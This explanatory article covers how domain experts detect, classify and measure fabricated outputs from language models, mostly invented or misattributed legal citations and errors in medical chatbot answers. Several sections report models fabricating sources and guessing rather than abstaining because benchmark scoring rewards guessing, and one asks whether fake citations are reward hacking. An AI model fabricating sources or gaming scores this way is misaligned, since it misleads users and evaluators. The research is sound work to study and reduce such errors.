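# Working with domain experts to detect and reduce fabricated outputs from language models

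## What fabricated outputs are and why specialists are needed to check them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce fluent text whether or not it is true. In 2025 a federal court in Nevada dealt with a filing in which a plaintiff without a lawyer relied on "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", a case that does not exist. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) use this filing in *Who Checks the Citations?* to illustrate a problem they found in more than 1,000 court filings.

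A citation like this is a fabrication, more commonly called a hallucination. A fabrication is content that a model presents as fact even though the model made it up or the source it cites does not support it. "Factual error" is a broader term for any false statement, whatever its cause. If a model repeats a popular myth from its training text, that is a factual error but not a fabrication, because the model did not invent the myth.

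Some fabrications are much harder to find than others. Graham v. Nyquist is an existence error, meaning that the cited case, paper or drug does not exist. A search of the right database will usually reveal this, although Liu and colleagues point out that searching for a nonexistent case can take a lot of time. A support error cites a real source for something it does not say. In a Pennsylvania lawsuit, a defence lawyer cited Blackwell v. Eskin, a real 2007 decision, for the rule that someone suing for defamation must show the precise content and origin of the statement. The decision contains no opinion on that question. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test of legal AI systems, has an example of each error involving statutes. "Article 1300" of the Chinese Civil Code is an existence error, because the code stops at Article 1260. Article 1062 is real, but it governs a married couple's joint property,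 so a model that cites it for their joint debts makes a support error.

A lookup would find both Blackwell and Article 1062. To catch the mistake, someone has to read the source and know the field well enough to see that it does not support the claim. This is the main reason to involve domain experts, people who trained and work in the field an output concerns, such as physicians, lawyers or research scientists. Long answers are harder to check. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, studied chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, and note that a checkable claim can be as small as one phrase in a page of sound or generic advice.

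### Why models fabricate

Developers first train a model on a huge body of text to predict the next word. This rewards plausible continuations, and nothing in the text marks which statements are true. That hardly matters for spelling and grammar, which follow patterns a model can learn, but a model can't work out a stranger's birthday from patterns. If the training text never mentions the birthday, the model can still produce a date in the right format, and it will almost always be wrong.

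Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) turned this intuition into a theorem in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a preprint from OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They prove that if a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, the rate of errors in what it generates is at least roughly twice its rate of mistakes when used to sort statements into valid and invalid ones. In a simplified setting with arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, the error rate is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model should make errors on at least about a fifth of birthdays, even if every sentence in the training text is true.

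Invented references are a prominent kind of fabrication, even though most real titles should appear many times in the training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the revised version that Nature published, that titles should be common because authors publicise their work. The invented references don't contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate, but they must have another cause. Kalai and colleagues tentatively suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

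Later rounds of training remove many such errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare and select models encourage them. Most benchmarks, the standard tests behind public rankings, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that the evidence does not settle the question. A guess can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

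OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Result on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, even though it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. The people whose preferences guide later training may add to the pressure on models to guess because, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often favour confident answers over hedged ones.

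Kalai and colleagues propose to charge for wrong answers and to state the charge in the question. The tester picks a confidence threshold *t*, at least 0 and below 1. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −*t*/(1 − *t*). If the model's answer has probability *c* of being correct, the expected score for answering is

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*c* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

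which is above zero only when *c* is above *t*. Take *t* = 0.75. A wrong answer then costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 preprint prints 2, a slip that the Nature version corrects). At a confidence of 0.6, answering brings 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so abstaining is better. Under ordinary scoring the same guess is worth +0.6.

For the Nature version, Kalai and colleagues tried the idea on four models, one each from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. They added a safeguard in which the model answers twice, compares the two answers and abstains if they conflict. On accuracy alone, GPT-5's score fell from 0.49 to 0.42 with the safeguard, although it also made fewer errors. When the prompt stated a penalty for errors, the safeguard improved every model's score. The models were also considerably overconfident. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9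 points, worse than a program that replies "I don't know" to everything. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary users seldom state a threshold, which limits how closely the test resembles real use.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) doubt that scoring is the root cause of fabrication. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, they argue that fabrication comes with the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. In their view, a transformer continues patterns of words and has no representation of the limits of its knowledge, so only an outside check against a trusted store of facts could stop fabrication.

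The strong form of this claim is hard to reconcile with the evidence. One of the two models in the table above abstained on half the questions and made about a third as many errors as the other. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) used the penalty rule as a training reward for a small model. It learned to abstain on about 19% of questions when the prompt set the threshold at 0.1, and on about 49% at 0.9. Accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from roughly 68% to 81%. That is still short of the 90% that the higher threshold requires, which supports Ackermann and Emanuilov's point that incentives have not fully solved the problem. In a reply to the preprint on ScienceAlert, Wei Xing raises the commercial objection that companies have little reason to change, because users want confident answers and working out how certain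 an answer is takes extra computation.

Nobody has yet shown directly that training rewards cause invented citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve openly available model versions, some trained only to predict the next word and some with later training. The fabrication rate was 56.7% in the versions with later training and 4.8% in the others. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply only in the versions with later training. One would expect this if training rewards answers that look well sourced, but also if later training simply teaches models to follow instructions, including an instruction to supply citations. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven".

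Developers commonly use two tools against fabrication, retrieval and model judges, but neither replaces the expert reader. Retrieval searches for documents and gives them to the model to answer from, but Naboulsi notes that fabrication persists in commercial legal tools that use it. A model judge is a language model that finds errors in another model's output or scores it. When Cecil and Freedman used GPT-5 as a judge, it found errors that human labellers had missed but also missed some that they had caught.

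### Measuring errors and agreement

Suppose an answer contains 100 statements, 10 of them fabricated. A reviewer flags 8 statements, and 6 of those are fabricated. Precision is the share of flagged statements that are fabricated, here 6 out of 8, or 75%. Recall is the share of fabricated statements that the reviewer flags, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. The same calculations apply to a model judge.

Both figures depend on reference labels, which researchers treat as correct. If a detector flags an error that the labelers missed, the flag counts as a false alarm. Cecil and Freedman warn that this alone can make a detector look poor.

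It therefore matters how far labellers agree, and raw agreement misleads when errors are rare. Let two labellers each flag 5 items out of 100, with no item in common. They agree on the 90 items that neither flagged, which sounds respectable, yet they have not agreed on a single error. Chance-corrected agreement exposes the problem. Two people who flag 5% of items at random would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

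(0.900 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these two did very slightly worse than chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, also works with more than two labellers and with missing labels.

Real data can look like this. Cecil and Freedman asked several people to judge whether each section of a chatbot's answer contained an error. Pairs of labellers agreed about 85% of the time, but alpha was only about 0.15. Nearly all the agreement was on sections that both people thought were fine, and both saw an error in just 2% of the comparisons. Part of the gap comes from how alpha treats rare categories, so a low value alone doesn't prove careless work.

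### What a "hallucination rate" counts

Published hallucination rates run from under 1% to well over half, and much of that spread comes from what researchers count. Liu and colleagues report that 6.57% of GPT-5.1's legal citations match no real case or attach the wrong name to a real one. This figure excludes support errors, and they call it a lower bound. OpenAI counts wrong answers to SimpleQA questions, so its rate measures factual error. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), a competition on Arabic question answering, counts any fabricated, unsupported or incorrect claim and gives each answer a single label.

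The error rate also depends on whether it counts all questions or only those the model answered. In OpenAI's table, gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% of all questions, but on 54% of the questions it chose to answer. For o4-mini, the two figures are 75% and 76%. The first rate is more useful for comparing how often models mislead people, and the second for comparing how far to trust their answers.

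The topic of a question can affect the fabrication rate more than any other factor. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, cites a rate of 0.6% for invented references when researchers asked ChatGPT about well-settled science. Naboulsi's survey of earlier work reports rates of 55% for GPT-3.5 references on academic questions, 47% for medical content, and 17 to 33% for legal research tools with retrieval. Because the topics differ, these figures are not a sound basis for ranking the systems.

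### Where specialists contribute

Specialists take part at five stages, beginning with defining what counts as an error. In Naboulsi's scheme, for example, a wrong detail in a reference is an ordinary error if the reference still points to the intended work, and a fabrication if it points to a different real one. Naboulsi concedes that critics could call this distinction arbitrary, and people who use references in their work are better placed to judge whether it is.

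Specialists then label real outputs. In first-pass annotation, a person reads an output and marks the errors. Adjudication is a second review that settles conflicts between the earlier labels. Cecil and Freedman had medical professionals, students and AI researchers do the first pass. They recruited medical experts and fact-checkers for adjudication through Prolific, an online recruitment platform, and relied on Prolific's certification of their skills.

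Specialists write test questions and verify the answers used for grading, as they did for the 4,000 Arabic questions in one dataset that Alansari and colleagues used. When a question has no single right answer, they may write a rubric, a list of criteria with points for scoring an open-ended reply. Developers can also use the rubric score in training, where it is called a rubric reward, through reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model towards outputs that score well. Specialists also supply reference texts for retrieval.

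The last stage is review in use, when a lawyer checks a brief before filing it or a physician reads a summary before acting on it. The danger at this stage is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when their own judgment or a quick check would have corrected it. Lawyers who filed fabricated citations have told courts that they lacked the time to check them. Liu and colleagues write that the checking then falls to opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges, who are badly placed to do it.

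## Sorting errors by type and by harm

The Bluebook, the citation manual that US courts and lawyers use, splits a case citation into the names of the parties, the volume and first page of the decision in a printed series called a reporter, the exact page relied on (the pincite), the court and year, and any later history of the case. Liu and colleagues point out that checking a citation means checking each of these parts. A 2026 change to court rules, which UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* quotes, requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", but a labeller or a program needs a more definite standard.

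### Five ways a legal citation can be wrong

Liu and colleagues drew five error types from court cases about faulty citations. Suppose a brief contains this invented sentence:

> An employer may not dismiss a worker for reporting unpaid overtime, because "a complaint to a supervisor is protected activity." *Marsh v. Doyle Foods*, 812 F.3d 340, 346 (7th Cir. 2016).

The reference is to volume 812 of the Federal Reporter, Third Series, where the decision should start on page 340 and the quotation should appear on page 346.

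| Error type | What would be wrong | What to look up | Who can judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | No decision has this reference | Volume and page in a case database | Anyone with access, or a program |
| Mismatched case name | The reference belongs to a case between other parties | The name attached to the reference | Anyone with access, or a program |
| Wrong page reference | Page 346 deals with something else | A copy with the printed page numbers | A program for a quotation, a legally trained reader for a paraphrase |
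| Misquotation | The opinion has different words | The full text | A program, by comparing the words |
| Misrepresented content | The court held that such complaints are not protected | The whole opinion | A lawyer |

The simple lookups can flag real citations as invented. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from appellate briefs that lawyers filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. CourtListener, a free archive of court opinions, had no match for 2,854 of them, mostly references to the commercial databases Westlaw and Lexis. A program that treats "not found" as "invented" would therefore raise a false alarm on about a tenth of the citations in ordinary human work. Page references are even harder to check, because free copies of an opinion often lack the printed page numbers.

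A program can be stricter than an expert about misquotations. To create test items, Liu and colleagues replaced one or two words in quotations with synonyms, so that a dispute that "falls within those carve-outs" became one that "resides within those exclusions". The altered quotation is false, though a lawyer might not object to it because the meaning is unchanged.

Misrepresented content is a support error, so judging it takes the most expertise. A second senior expert on the research team reviewed 40 of these labels and agreed with 38 (95%). The other two were borderline. This agreement is reassuring, but the sample is small and the reviewer co-wrote the paper.

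A single citation can have several of these faults. The categories depend on the legal system. *LexAgentHallu*, whose developers worked with licensed practitioners of Chinese law, has categories for citing the wrong paragraph or item of a statute and for confusing the rank of two legal sources, but none for a mismatched case name.

### Judging the answer and its source separately

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, labelled whole answers from legal research tools rather than single citations. They ask first whether the answer is correct, and then, if it is, whether its sources support it. Their example is the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

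- "Yes", citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, is correct and grounded.
- "Yes", citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is correct but misgrounded.
- "Yes", with no citation, is correct but ungrounded.
- "No" is incorrect.

Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded. They count ungrounded answers and refusals as incomplete, because these assert nothing false. In computer science, an answer is grounded if it follows the documents the search supplied. Their legal definition also requires those documents to be the right ones, so an answer that faithfully reports a case from the wrong jurisdiction is misgrounded.

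The two schemes classify some errors differently. Magesh and colleagues count a false statement of law with no citation as a hallucination, but Liu and colleagues have no category for it. A quotation that replaces one word with a harmless synonym is an error under Liu and colleagues' scheme but would probably count as grounded under the other. Magesh and colleagues' "incorrect" category covers every false statement, so the hallucination rate they report includes factual errors that are not fabrications.

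Companies have used narrower definitions of hallucination. One Thomson Reuters executive appeared to use the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues consider that claim true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. They note that, by this standard, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would be free of hallucinations.

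Other people can apply the scheme from its written instructions. A fourth labeller, who had seen only those instructions, relabelled 48 answers and chose the original label for 85.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.77.

### Equal error rates, unequal risk

Neither legal scheme scores how much damage an error could do. Take two medical chatbots that each make an error in 20 of 100 answers. Model A gives 18 untraceable references, one invented appliance and one invented treatment protocol. Model B gives 8 untraceable references, 4 invented appliances and 8 invented protocols. Suppose a clinic considers an invented appliance three times as bad as an untraceable reference, and an invented protocol ten times as bad:

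- Model A: 18 × 1 + 1 × 3 + 1 × 10 = 31
- Model B: 8 × 1 + 4 × 3 + 8 × 10 = 100

Model B poses about three times the risk at the same error rate. The size of the gap depends on the weights, which are a value judgement. With weights of 1, 1 and 2, the totals would be 21 and 28.

Clinicians can use published scales to rate harm. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians sorted wrong treatment steps into the World Health Organization's classes of harm: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. "Severe" includes outcomes that require life-saving intervention and shorten life expectancy.

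*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) combines the WHO definitions with the RAND/UCLA method, in which experts rate an action's expected benefits against its expected harms on a scale from 1 to 9. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions across 100 cases. A 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that taking it could. Scores of 8 and 2 stand for moderate harm, 7 and 3 for mild harm, and 4 to 6 for uncertain cases. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it as severe. A program can then score any treatment plan against these ratings.

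Some researchers don't use weights. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test of models that read Indian outpatient prescriptions, counts invented clinical values separately from invented administrative details, which its developers class as "wrong, not dangerous". Readers can weigh the two counts themselves.

### The orthodontic audit

In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) tested whether a model's overall error rate is a good guide to clinical risk. They asked five models 100 orthodontic questions, once each and without web search. Three outside orthodontists had rated the questions for relevance and clarity, giving a content validity index of 0.923 out of 1. In 45 questions, the researchers had planted a nonexistent item, such as a made-up bracket system among real ones or a fictitious index for measuring skull X-rays.

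They sorted errors into three tiers according to what a clinician who believed the answer might do:

- **Clinical:** the error could change treatment. Examples are an invented protocol, a superseded clinical claim or a wrong number.
- **Operational:** the error could waste time or money, as when a clinician tries to order an appliance that does not exist.
- **Epistemic:** the error makes the answer harder to check. Examples are an untraceable citation or a discovery credited to the wrong person.

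Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained at least one error, but only 65 (13.0%) had one in the clinical tier. Each model gave 100 answers, so the figures below are both counts and percentages. An answer can appear in several tiers.

| Model | Any error | Clinical | Operational | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 | 10 | 17 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85 | 11 | 15 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95 | 15 | 23 | 91 |
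| GPT-4o | 96 | 13 | 20 | 94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 16 | 23 | 100 |

Llama 3.3 made the most errors and had the highest rate of clinical errors, but the evidence that it was the most dangerous model is weak. The gap between it and Claude Opus 4.5 is 27 points for any error but 6 points for clinical errors. On six questions Llama made a clinical error and Claude did not, and the reverse never happened. This difference is not statistically significant after a correction for comparing ten pairs of models (p = 0.313). The test had only a 56% chance of detecting a gap of that size, so the result does not show that the models are equally safe either.

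The two measures rank the models in the same order except that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o swap places, so Allaf and Ozcan overstate the change when they conclude that the rankings differ. Their stronger finding is that citation habits drive the overall rate. Llama gave 10.8 citations per answer, of which 48.9% were untraceable, or about five per answer. Claude gave 3.0, of which 15.8% were untraceable, or about one for every two answers.

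The overall rate also depends on how the researchers count failed lookups. The 89.8% includes citations they could not check because the database request failed. Without those, the rate is 74.2%. A program also flagged 53 answers for unsourced numbers, but the two researchers, both orthodontists, reviewed them and found a wrong value in only nine.

The audit's main weakness is that Allaf and Ozcan defined the tiers themselves, after their primary analysis, and no outside clinician rated the harm in any answer. They tried six definitions of the clinical tier, and its share ranged from 11.4% to 43.6%. Counting invented appliances as clinical errors would almost double the reported figure, to 24.8%. Arguably they should count, because planning treatment around a device that does not exist is a clinical mistake.

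The low ranking of citation errors is also disputable. Magesh and colleagues suspect that a real case cited for a point it does not support is more dangerous than an invented one, because it is harder to spot. A legal argument often depends on the case it cites, whereas sound medical advice remains sound even if its reference is fake.

Asking clinicians to rate each error would help, though they would not always agree. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted single errors in medical answers and showed 117 pairs of original and altered answers to 12 reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist. Two people reviewed each pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, the reviewer judged that the error would change diagnosis or management, but the two reviewers agreed on only 69.2% of the pairs. Four of the 13 types of planted error accounted for much of the disagreement.

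### Test questions about things that do not exist

Experts can disagree about the correct answer to a question. Allaf and Ozcan cite an earlier orthodontic study in which the three specialists who set the reference answers agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.491). Asking a model about something invented avoids this problem. If a bracket system does not exist, any detailed description of it is wrong, so experts do not have to agree on a correct one. Allaf and Ozcan's program marked an answer as a fabrication if it was at least 500 characters long and contained none of 36 patterns of cautious wording.

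Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, did this on a much larger scale. They split real terms and names into parts and recombined them, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry", for example. They then discarded every name that appeared in a collection of web pages, books and academic papers with more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which left more than 62,000 names. They counted any answer that gave information about one of these names as a hallucination, and used a language model to judge whether the tested model had abstained.

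The wording of the question made a large difference. Six widely used open models treated an invented thing as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4% when asked what its name meant. Specialist training did not reliably reduce fabrication. Google's medical model MedGemma fabricated less than its general counterpart (47% against 90%), but the legal model SaulLM fabricated more than its general counterpart (90% against 64%).

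The label's reliability depends on how strong the evidence is that the thing does not exist. Jung and Gonen acknowledge that their collection may lack some real terms, including any coined after 2023. Recombination can also produce a phrase that makes sense. One of their invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis", but levamisole is a real drug that can cause skin reactions, so a physician could reasonably explain the phrase. Two fluent English speakers rated how plausible and specific the generated names sounded, but a specialist in each field would be better placed to catch such cases.

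Abstaining is not always safe. Jung and Gonen read 64 answers in which a model had declined to describe an invented thing, and 11 of them contained false or invented claims about something related.

These tests measure how easily a false premise misleads a model, so their rates do not carry over to everyday use. In the orthodontic audit, 26.7% of answers to questions with a planted invention had a clinical error, compared with 1.8% of the other answers. Part of that gap comes from the scoring rules, which counted "invented protocol" errors only for questions with a planted invention. But Jung and Gonen offer evidence that the results matter beyond the test. Models' abstention rates on invented names correlated strongly with those on rare real names (0.755) and much less with those on common real names (0.322).

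### Where definitions remain contested

An answer can be dangerous without containing a false statement. Wu and colleagues found that omissions, such as failing to recommend an essential test, made up more than 80% of severe errors. They add that their strict scoring program often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Farrow and colleagues include omission in their list of 13 types of medical hallucination, although they define a hallucination as a convincing response that is factually incorrect. *LexAgentHallu* likewise counts an ignored exception or an omitted material fact. Magesh and colleagues, however, label a partial answer as correct. The field usually defines fabrication in a way that excludes omissions, so a low fabrication rate is little evidence of whether a model leaves out something vital.

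Outdated guidance is hard to classify because the source is real and may once have supported the claim. Liu and colleagues have no category for it. The scholar Damien Charlotin, who keeps a public database of court decisions involving AI errors, records repealed law separately from fabricated and misrepresented authorities. Magesh and colleagues count answers that rely on outdated law as incorrect. In one of their examples, a research tool cited a valid case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, but relied on that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Checking that the cited case exists and is still valid would have missed the problem.

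Researchers also disagree about overconfident wording. Farrow and colleagues treat unwarranted certainty as an error in its own right. Allaf and Ozcan record it separately from content, since a fabricated protocol can still mislead someone when the model introduces it with "possibly". Their own scoring did not fully separate the two. Clinical errors appeared in 59 of 175 unhedged answers about planted inventions and in only 1 of 50 hedged ones, but the rules counted an answer about an invented protocol as a clinical error only if it was unhedged. They therefore looked at seven answers with wrong numbers, which the hedging rule did not affect. One was among the 57 hedged answers in the whole audit and six were among the 443 unhedged ones, too few to show whether hedged answers are safer.

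## How specialists label errors, and how many they miss

A team's error counts depend on readers noticing the errors, however carefully the team defines them. Cecil and Freedman measured how often readers notice them. For each chatbot answer in their dataset, MDHJudgments, they kept the labels from every reader and from a model judge, then paid two more groups of people to rule on the disagreements.

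### From an answer to a set of labels

The answers are about children's infections and cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs and digestion. A language model proposed questions that a patient or parent might ask, and a researcher picked the realistic ones. Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 then wrote 541 answers. GPT-4.1 wrote 140 of them under a prompt designed to insert a factual error, so the dataset can't be used to estimate how often chatbots err in ordinary use. It is meant for testing the people and programs that look for errors.

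One label for a whole answer hides small errors, while labelling claim by claim requires everyone to agree where a claim begins and ends. Cecil and Freedman took a middle course and cut each answer at its line breaks, which gave about eight sections per answer. Twenty people did the first-pass annotation: eight medical professionals, six students in medical training and six AI researchers. They worked through each answer in the same order:

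1. Rate the whole answer from 1 (inaccurate) to 3 (accurate).
2. Mark which sections contain a medical claim.
3. Mark each claim section as correct, incorrect or disputed among doctors, and note any misplaced certainty, risk or urgency.
4. Write a comment on anything that looks wrong.

The students and AI researchers had to find at least one trustworthy source for each answer, while the medical professionals could rely on what they already knew.

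At least two people labelled 1,741 of the sections that contained claims. They disagreed about 402 of these and were unanimous on the other 1,339, but they unanimously found an error in only six. The resulting alpha, about 0.15, does not show whether labellers overlooked errors, clicked the wrong button or held different views, so Cecil and Freedman sent the disputes to adjudicators.

### Choosing what the adjudicators read

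There were 2,161 sections with claims, including those that only one person had labelled, and having specialists read them all would have been expensive. Cecil and Freedman borrowed pooling from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems. TREC's organisers collect whatever any person or program has found, and assessors judge only that pool.

GPT-5 served as the model judge. It received each section with the question and some context, and had to return a verdict and a reason of one or two sentences. The prompt warned that errors were fairly rare and told the model to be very confident before reporting one. The final pool held 834 sections:

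- 402 on which first-pass labellers disagreed
- 389 that only GPT-5 had flagged
- 35 from answers with a planted error that nobody had found
- 8 that first-pass labellers had flagged and GPT-5 had passed

Two groups recruited through Prolific then judged every section. The 21 medical experts came from its pool of general practitioners. They worked without looking anything up, and chose between an error that would hinder the patient, a minor error, no error, and "needs more research". They then read the comments from the labellers and GPT-5, without being told which were which. Anyone who had chosen "no error" or "needs more research" judged the section again. The 156 fact-checkers had to find a web source, paste in the relevant sentences and explain how they related to the section and the comments.

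### Who found the errors

Medical experts ruled that 692 of the 834 sections contained an error, and fact-checkers ruled that 596 did. Cecil and Freedman built reference labels by adding these rulings to the sections on which first-pass labellers agreed, and left out sections on which adjudicators of the same kind split. They then scored each detector:

| Detector | Reference labels | Precision | Recall |
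|---|---|---|---|
| One first-pass labeller | With medical experts' rulings | 87% | 21% |
| One first-pass labeller | With fact-checkers' rulings | 75% | 20% |
| GPT-5, original run | With medical experts' rulings | 90% | 71% |
| GPT-5, original run | With fact-checkers' rulings | 90% | 80% |
| GPT-5, original run | Unanimous first-pass labels only | 2% | 83% |
| GPT-5, nine new runs (median) | With medical experts' rulings | 82% | 67% |
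| Gemini 3.5 Flash, nine runs (median) | With medical experts' rulings | 83% | 59% |

A single labeller was usually right when flagging a section but found only about one error in five. A dataset with one human label per section would therefore contain few false alarms but miss most errors.

Medical training did not raise recall. Judged by the medical experts' rulings, the medical professionals found 12% of errors, the students 22% and the AI researchers 37%. The groups labelled different sections, so these rates are not directly comparable. Cecil and Freedman suggest that the professionals may have relied on their own knowledge while the others had to look things up. If so, a labelling project should require everyone to check sources, whatever their qualifications.

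A change in the instructions explains some of the misses. First-pass labellers did not have to verify references, but medical adjudicators could count a nonexistent publication as a minor error. Of the sections the adjudicators ruled wrong, 21% had a comment about citations and 22% had one about missing information, which was also not a first-pass error category. Many of these sections had other faults too, so the percentages do not show how much of the gap the change explains. The misses were not all trivial, as medical experts saw an error serious enough to hinder the patient in 35% of their initial judgements.

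GPT-5 and people missed different errors. GPT-5 flagged 592 sections in the pool, and medical experts upheld about 530 of those flags. It passed the other 242, but the experts found errors in about 173 of them. Human labellers had flagged all but 35 of the 242, so they must have caught errors in at least 138 or so of the sections GPT-5 passed. People also mentioned citations more often, in 28% of the students' comments and 29% of the AI researchers', compared with 16% of GPT-5's.

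People's overall ratings were even less reliable than their section labels. The correlation between an answer's overall rating and its share of faulty sections was −0.39, where −1 would be a perfect match. Most of the longer answers with the top rating had at least one faulty section. When an answer had only one or two sections and all of them were faulty, the most common overall rating was "accurate". A test that collects only one rating per answer will pass many answers like these.

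### Why the same judge scores 2% and 90%

The 2% in the table comes from the same GPT-5 output as the 90%. Only six of the 1,339 sections with unanimous first-pass labels count as errors. GPT-5 flagged five of those six, a recall of 83%, but it also flagged a few hundred sections that every labeller had passed. If it flagged 250 sections in total, for example, its precision would be 5/250, or 2%.

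Medical experts then read those sections and found that nine out of ten of the detector's flags were right. A hospital that relied on the labels from before this review would have rejected the detector.

Pooling is biased towards the detectors that helped to build the pool. Adjudicators checked the flags from GPT-5's original run that a labeller had disagreed with, but nobody has checked what a new detector flags outside the pool. This may be why precision fell to 82% when Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 again. Recall also fell, but Gemini, which had not contributed to the pool, still found almost three times as many errors as an individual labeller.

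The larger gap is that no adjudicator read the 1,327 undisputed sections. The reference labels omit any errors there that everyone missed, so the recall figures for the labellers and for GPT-5's original run are probably too high.

### How far to trust the adjudicators

Medical experts said they needed more research in 12% of their judgements, and fact-checkers said so in 35% before they began searching. After reading the comments, the medical experts decided that nearly all the sections they had been unsure about contained errors. The question made this likely by asking them to judge the section "assuming the comments are correct". They could still answer that there was no error, and about two-thirds of those who had found none at first kept that answer.

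The medical experts judged that the section contained an error 65% of the time before seeing the comments and 85% of the time afterwards, so just under a quarter of the errors they confirmed depend on the comments. They were not blind even at the start, because the first question told them that some reviewers had noticed issues with the excerpt. GPT-5 had written about half of the comments, so its arguments helped shape the labels later used to score it. First-pass labellers also had higher precision when measured against the medical experts' rulings (87%) than against the fact-checkers' (75%). Cecil and Freedman suggest that comments may have influenced the medical experts more.

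A comment can also help an expert catch a missed error. One chatbot answer listed Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as causes of greasy stools. A medical expert saw no error until reading GPT-5's comment that ulcerative colitis affects only the colon and does not usually cause greasy stools. The expert agreed, because the body absorbs fat further up the gut, and changed the verdict to a major error.

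In another case, GPT-5 objected to a statement that people with cystic fibrosis need 200 to 300% of the usual calories. A fact-checker found a hospital guide that gave 30 to 50% extra for many teenagers, and agreed with the objection. The medical expert replied that many children with the disease need two to three times the usual amount. Both recorded a major error because the section contained other mistakes, so the final label does not show that they disagreed about the calories.

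*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) also reports that when models and the original human labellers disagreed about summaries, adjudicators mostly sided with the models, especially when a model gave detailed reasons and marked the passage. In one dataset, the share of summaries labelled as containing a hallucination rose from 18.4% to 20.5% after adjudication. The models may have noticed subtle errors, or their written arguments may simply have been persuasive. Researchers could separate the two explanations by including some fluent but wrong comments and counting how often adjudicators accept them.

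Adjudicators also disagree. Pairs of medical experts gave the same verdict on 81% of the 114 sections that two of them read, but alpha was only 0.05 because almost every verdict was "error". Pairs of fact-checkers agreed on 67% of sections, and pairs made up of a medical expert and a fact-checker agreed on about 73%.

Some of these disputes come from the method, because a failed search is weak evidence that a claim is false. A chatbot wrote that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, can cause long-term fatigue. The fact-checker searched the websites of major hospitals, found no mention of this and labelled the claim a fabrication. The medical expert recognised the fatigue as a possible complication. Searches of a free legal database can similarly miss real court cases.

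### Re-checking existing labels

Labels from specialists in the right field turn out to be incomplete too. Yarmohammadi, DeLucia and colleagues (2026), in *MedExpert*, published 540 chatbot answers on prenatal care and young adults' mental health, with labels from clinicians in those fields. Clinicians had also written the 108 questions, according to *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), and five models answered each one. Cecil and Freedman ran their GPT-5 judge on this dataset and gave medical experts 124 sections on which it disagreed with the original labels:

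| Who flagged the section | Sections | Ruled an error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 only | 65 | 51 (78%) |
| MedExpert's clinicians only | 59 | 32 (54%) |

The clinicians missed at least 51 errors, and GPT-5 missed 32 that the clinicians found. Some of the 51 were minor, such as an answer that said a patient has her feet in stirrups during amniocentesis, a test in which a doctor draws fluid from the womb through the abdomen. Another answer said that mild bleeding after the test is normal. The adjudicator rated this as a major error because bleeding is a reason to call a clinician.

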